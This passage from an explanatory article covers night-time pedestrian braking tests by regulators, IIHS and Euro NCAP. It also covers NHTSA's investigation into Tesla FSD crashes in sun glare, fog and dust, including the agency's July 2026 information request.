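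NHTSA could instead set different deadlines for different lighting conditions. If current cars already pass the daylight pedestrian tests, those tests could become compulsory in 2029 and the hardest dark tests in 2031. NHTSA's original 2023 proposal would have staggered some pedestrian requirements by a year. Splitting the deadline would preserve some of the benefit, though carmakers would have to certify their cars twice.

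### How insurers and Euro NCAP test at night

Ratings for car buyers can reveal differences between cars that a legal minimum does not. IIHS introduced its pedestrian test in 2019 and later added night runs. An adult dummy crosses the road or stands near the edge of the lane, and the car approaches with low beams in some runs and high beams in others. Cars earn points for slowing down, so a car that slows from 25 mph to 5 mph before contact scores better than one that doesn't brake, although both would fail under FMVSS 127.

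When the institute published its first night ratings in 2022, only 4 of 23 vehicles earned the top rating, while 12 earned the lowest passing rating or no credit. Most of the same vehicles had done well in daytime tests.

Crash data show a similar pattern. NHTSA quotes the institute's 2022 estimate that pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 25–27%, but this average hides a large difference by lighting. The reduction was about a third in daylight and on lit roads at night, while on unlit roads at night the researchers found no difference between cars with and without the system. These systems were older than those on sale now, and a crash study cannot control for every difference between the two groups of cars.

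In January 2025, the institute reported an experiment on pedestrian clothing. Researchers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, towards a crossing dummy at night at 25 mph. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black clothes, a reflective jacket or reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80% of their runs, while the Subaru hit it in only one run. Reflective material could worsen the performance of the Honda and the Mazda, although it makes people much easier for drivers to see.

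Bright strips on a dark body may break up the outline that a detector has learned to recognise, but a track result cannot confirm this. The experiment shows that a car's result with a mannequin in ordinary clothes may not apply to a road worker, and neither FMVSS 127 nor the usual IIHS rating tests for this difference. The experiment covered only three models, so it does not show how common the problem is.

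Euro NCAP, which rates cars sold in Europe, has included night-time pedestrian tests since 2018. Its 2026 protocols add variations on the standard scenarios, including changes in lighting and in the target's appearance. This makes it harder for a carmaker to tune a system to one mannequin on one path. A dry test track still has few of the wet reflections, crowds and half-hidden people found on a city street, and low sun is still hard to schedule and repeat.

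### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

An NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) centres on glare. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021.

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), on 17 October 2024. It lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles.

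On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death. In 2024 the suspected defect was that FSD did not react properly to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses instead on what NHTSA calls degradation detection, the system that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

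### Noticing that the camera cannot see

When a detector misses a car in glare, its output is the same as for an empty road, so the output gives no warning of the miss. A separate program therefore has to check whether the view is clear enough, for example by looking for saturated pixels, low contrast or a drop in confidence scores. If the view is too poor, the program can alert the driver, slow the car or hand over control.

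The alert must come early enough for the driver to react and brake. Suppose a Tesla travels at 90 km/h (25 m/s) towards a stopped car, and the driver needs 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The Tesla travels 50 m before the driver brakes and another 45 m before it stops, so the alert must come at least 95 m before the stopped car, or 3.8 seconds at the initial speed. If glare has cut the detector's range to 40 m, waiting until it detects the car leaves the driver only 1.6 seconds at that speed.

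Making the program more sensitive causes more false alarms. Suppose the view is dangerously poor in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving, and the program catches 95 of them. If it also raises an alarm in 2% of the other minutes, it produces 1,998 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real, so drivers would soon learn to ignore them.

NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

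Tesla began work on an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. If that is right, the update is a useful improvement, but it probably would not have changed the other six crashes.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The term suggests that the network receives raw sensor data. Raw data could well help in glare, but not where pixels are saturated or where fog has scattered the light before it reaches the lens. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

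### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, asks for much of what a condition-by-condition test would provide. Tesla had until 12 August to answer. The request covers:

- the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the time from the first appearance of an obscured view to its recognition, to the alert and to FSD switching off;
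- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences for two versions of the warning program;
- how many training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust.

With these figures, NHTSA could tell whether the program rarely detects glare or detects it too late, and whether glare was rare in the training data. NHTSA also asks for the alarm threshold and any trade-offs Tesla saw when it tried to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

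In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also wants to know why, and what tests Tesla ran on drivers' ability to notice the alert.

The letter also quotes 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". But according to a footnote on Tesla's website, FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Drivers who believe Musk's statement are less likely to be watching the road when the cameras fail.

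NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that a car's own equipment can address, such as ordinary darkness, for which it has headlamps, and rain, for which it has wipers. A Tesla that failed to detect a pedestrian on a dark road in clear air might therefore fall outside the investigation. FMVSS 127 covers that case in track tests but excludes low sun and fog.

### What crash reports can show

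Crash reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test. A track test might combine glare with a stopped car, but it is unlikely to add dust, a distracted driver and an alert without a chime. Engineers can also run new software on the recorded video to see whether the software would have recognised the danger sooner, though the car's later movements might then have been different.

One well-documented crash is enough to show that a failure is possible, but nine crashes are not enough to calculate how often it happens, because nobody has published how far Teslas drive on FSD in glare, fog and dust. If they had driven 10 million miles in those conditions, the rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles. If they had driven a billion, it would be 0.009.

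NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but these figures do not separate miles driven in clear conditions from miles driven in poor visibility. Tesla could estimate the split by labelling the visibility in a random sample of FSD trips. To judge whether FSD adds risk, NHTSA would also need the crash rate of human drivers in the same conditions.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Many failures never become crashes, because the driver brakes in time or the road is empty. NHTSA would learn far more about the warning system from a record of those cases, with the visibility and the time of each alert, than from a tenth crash.
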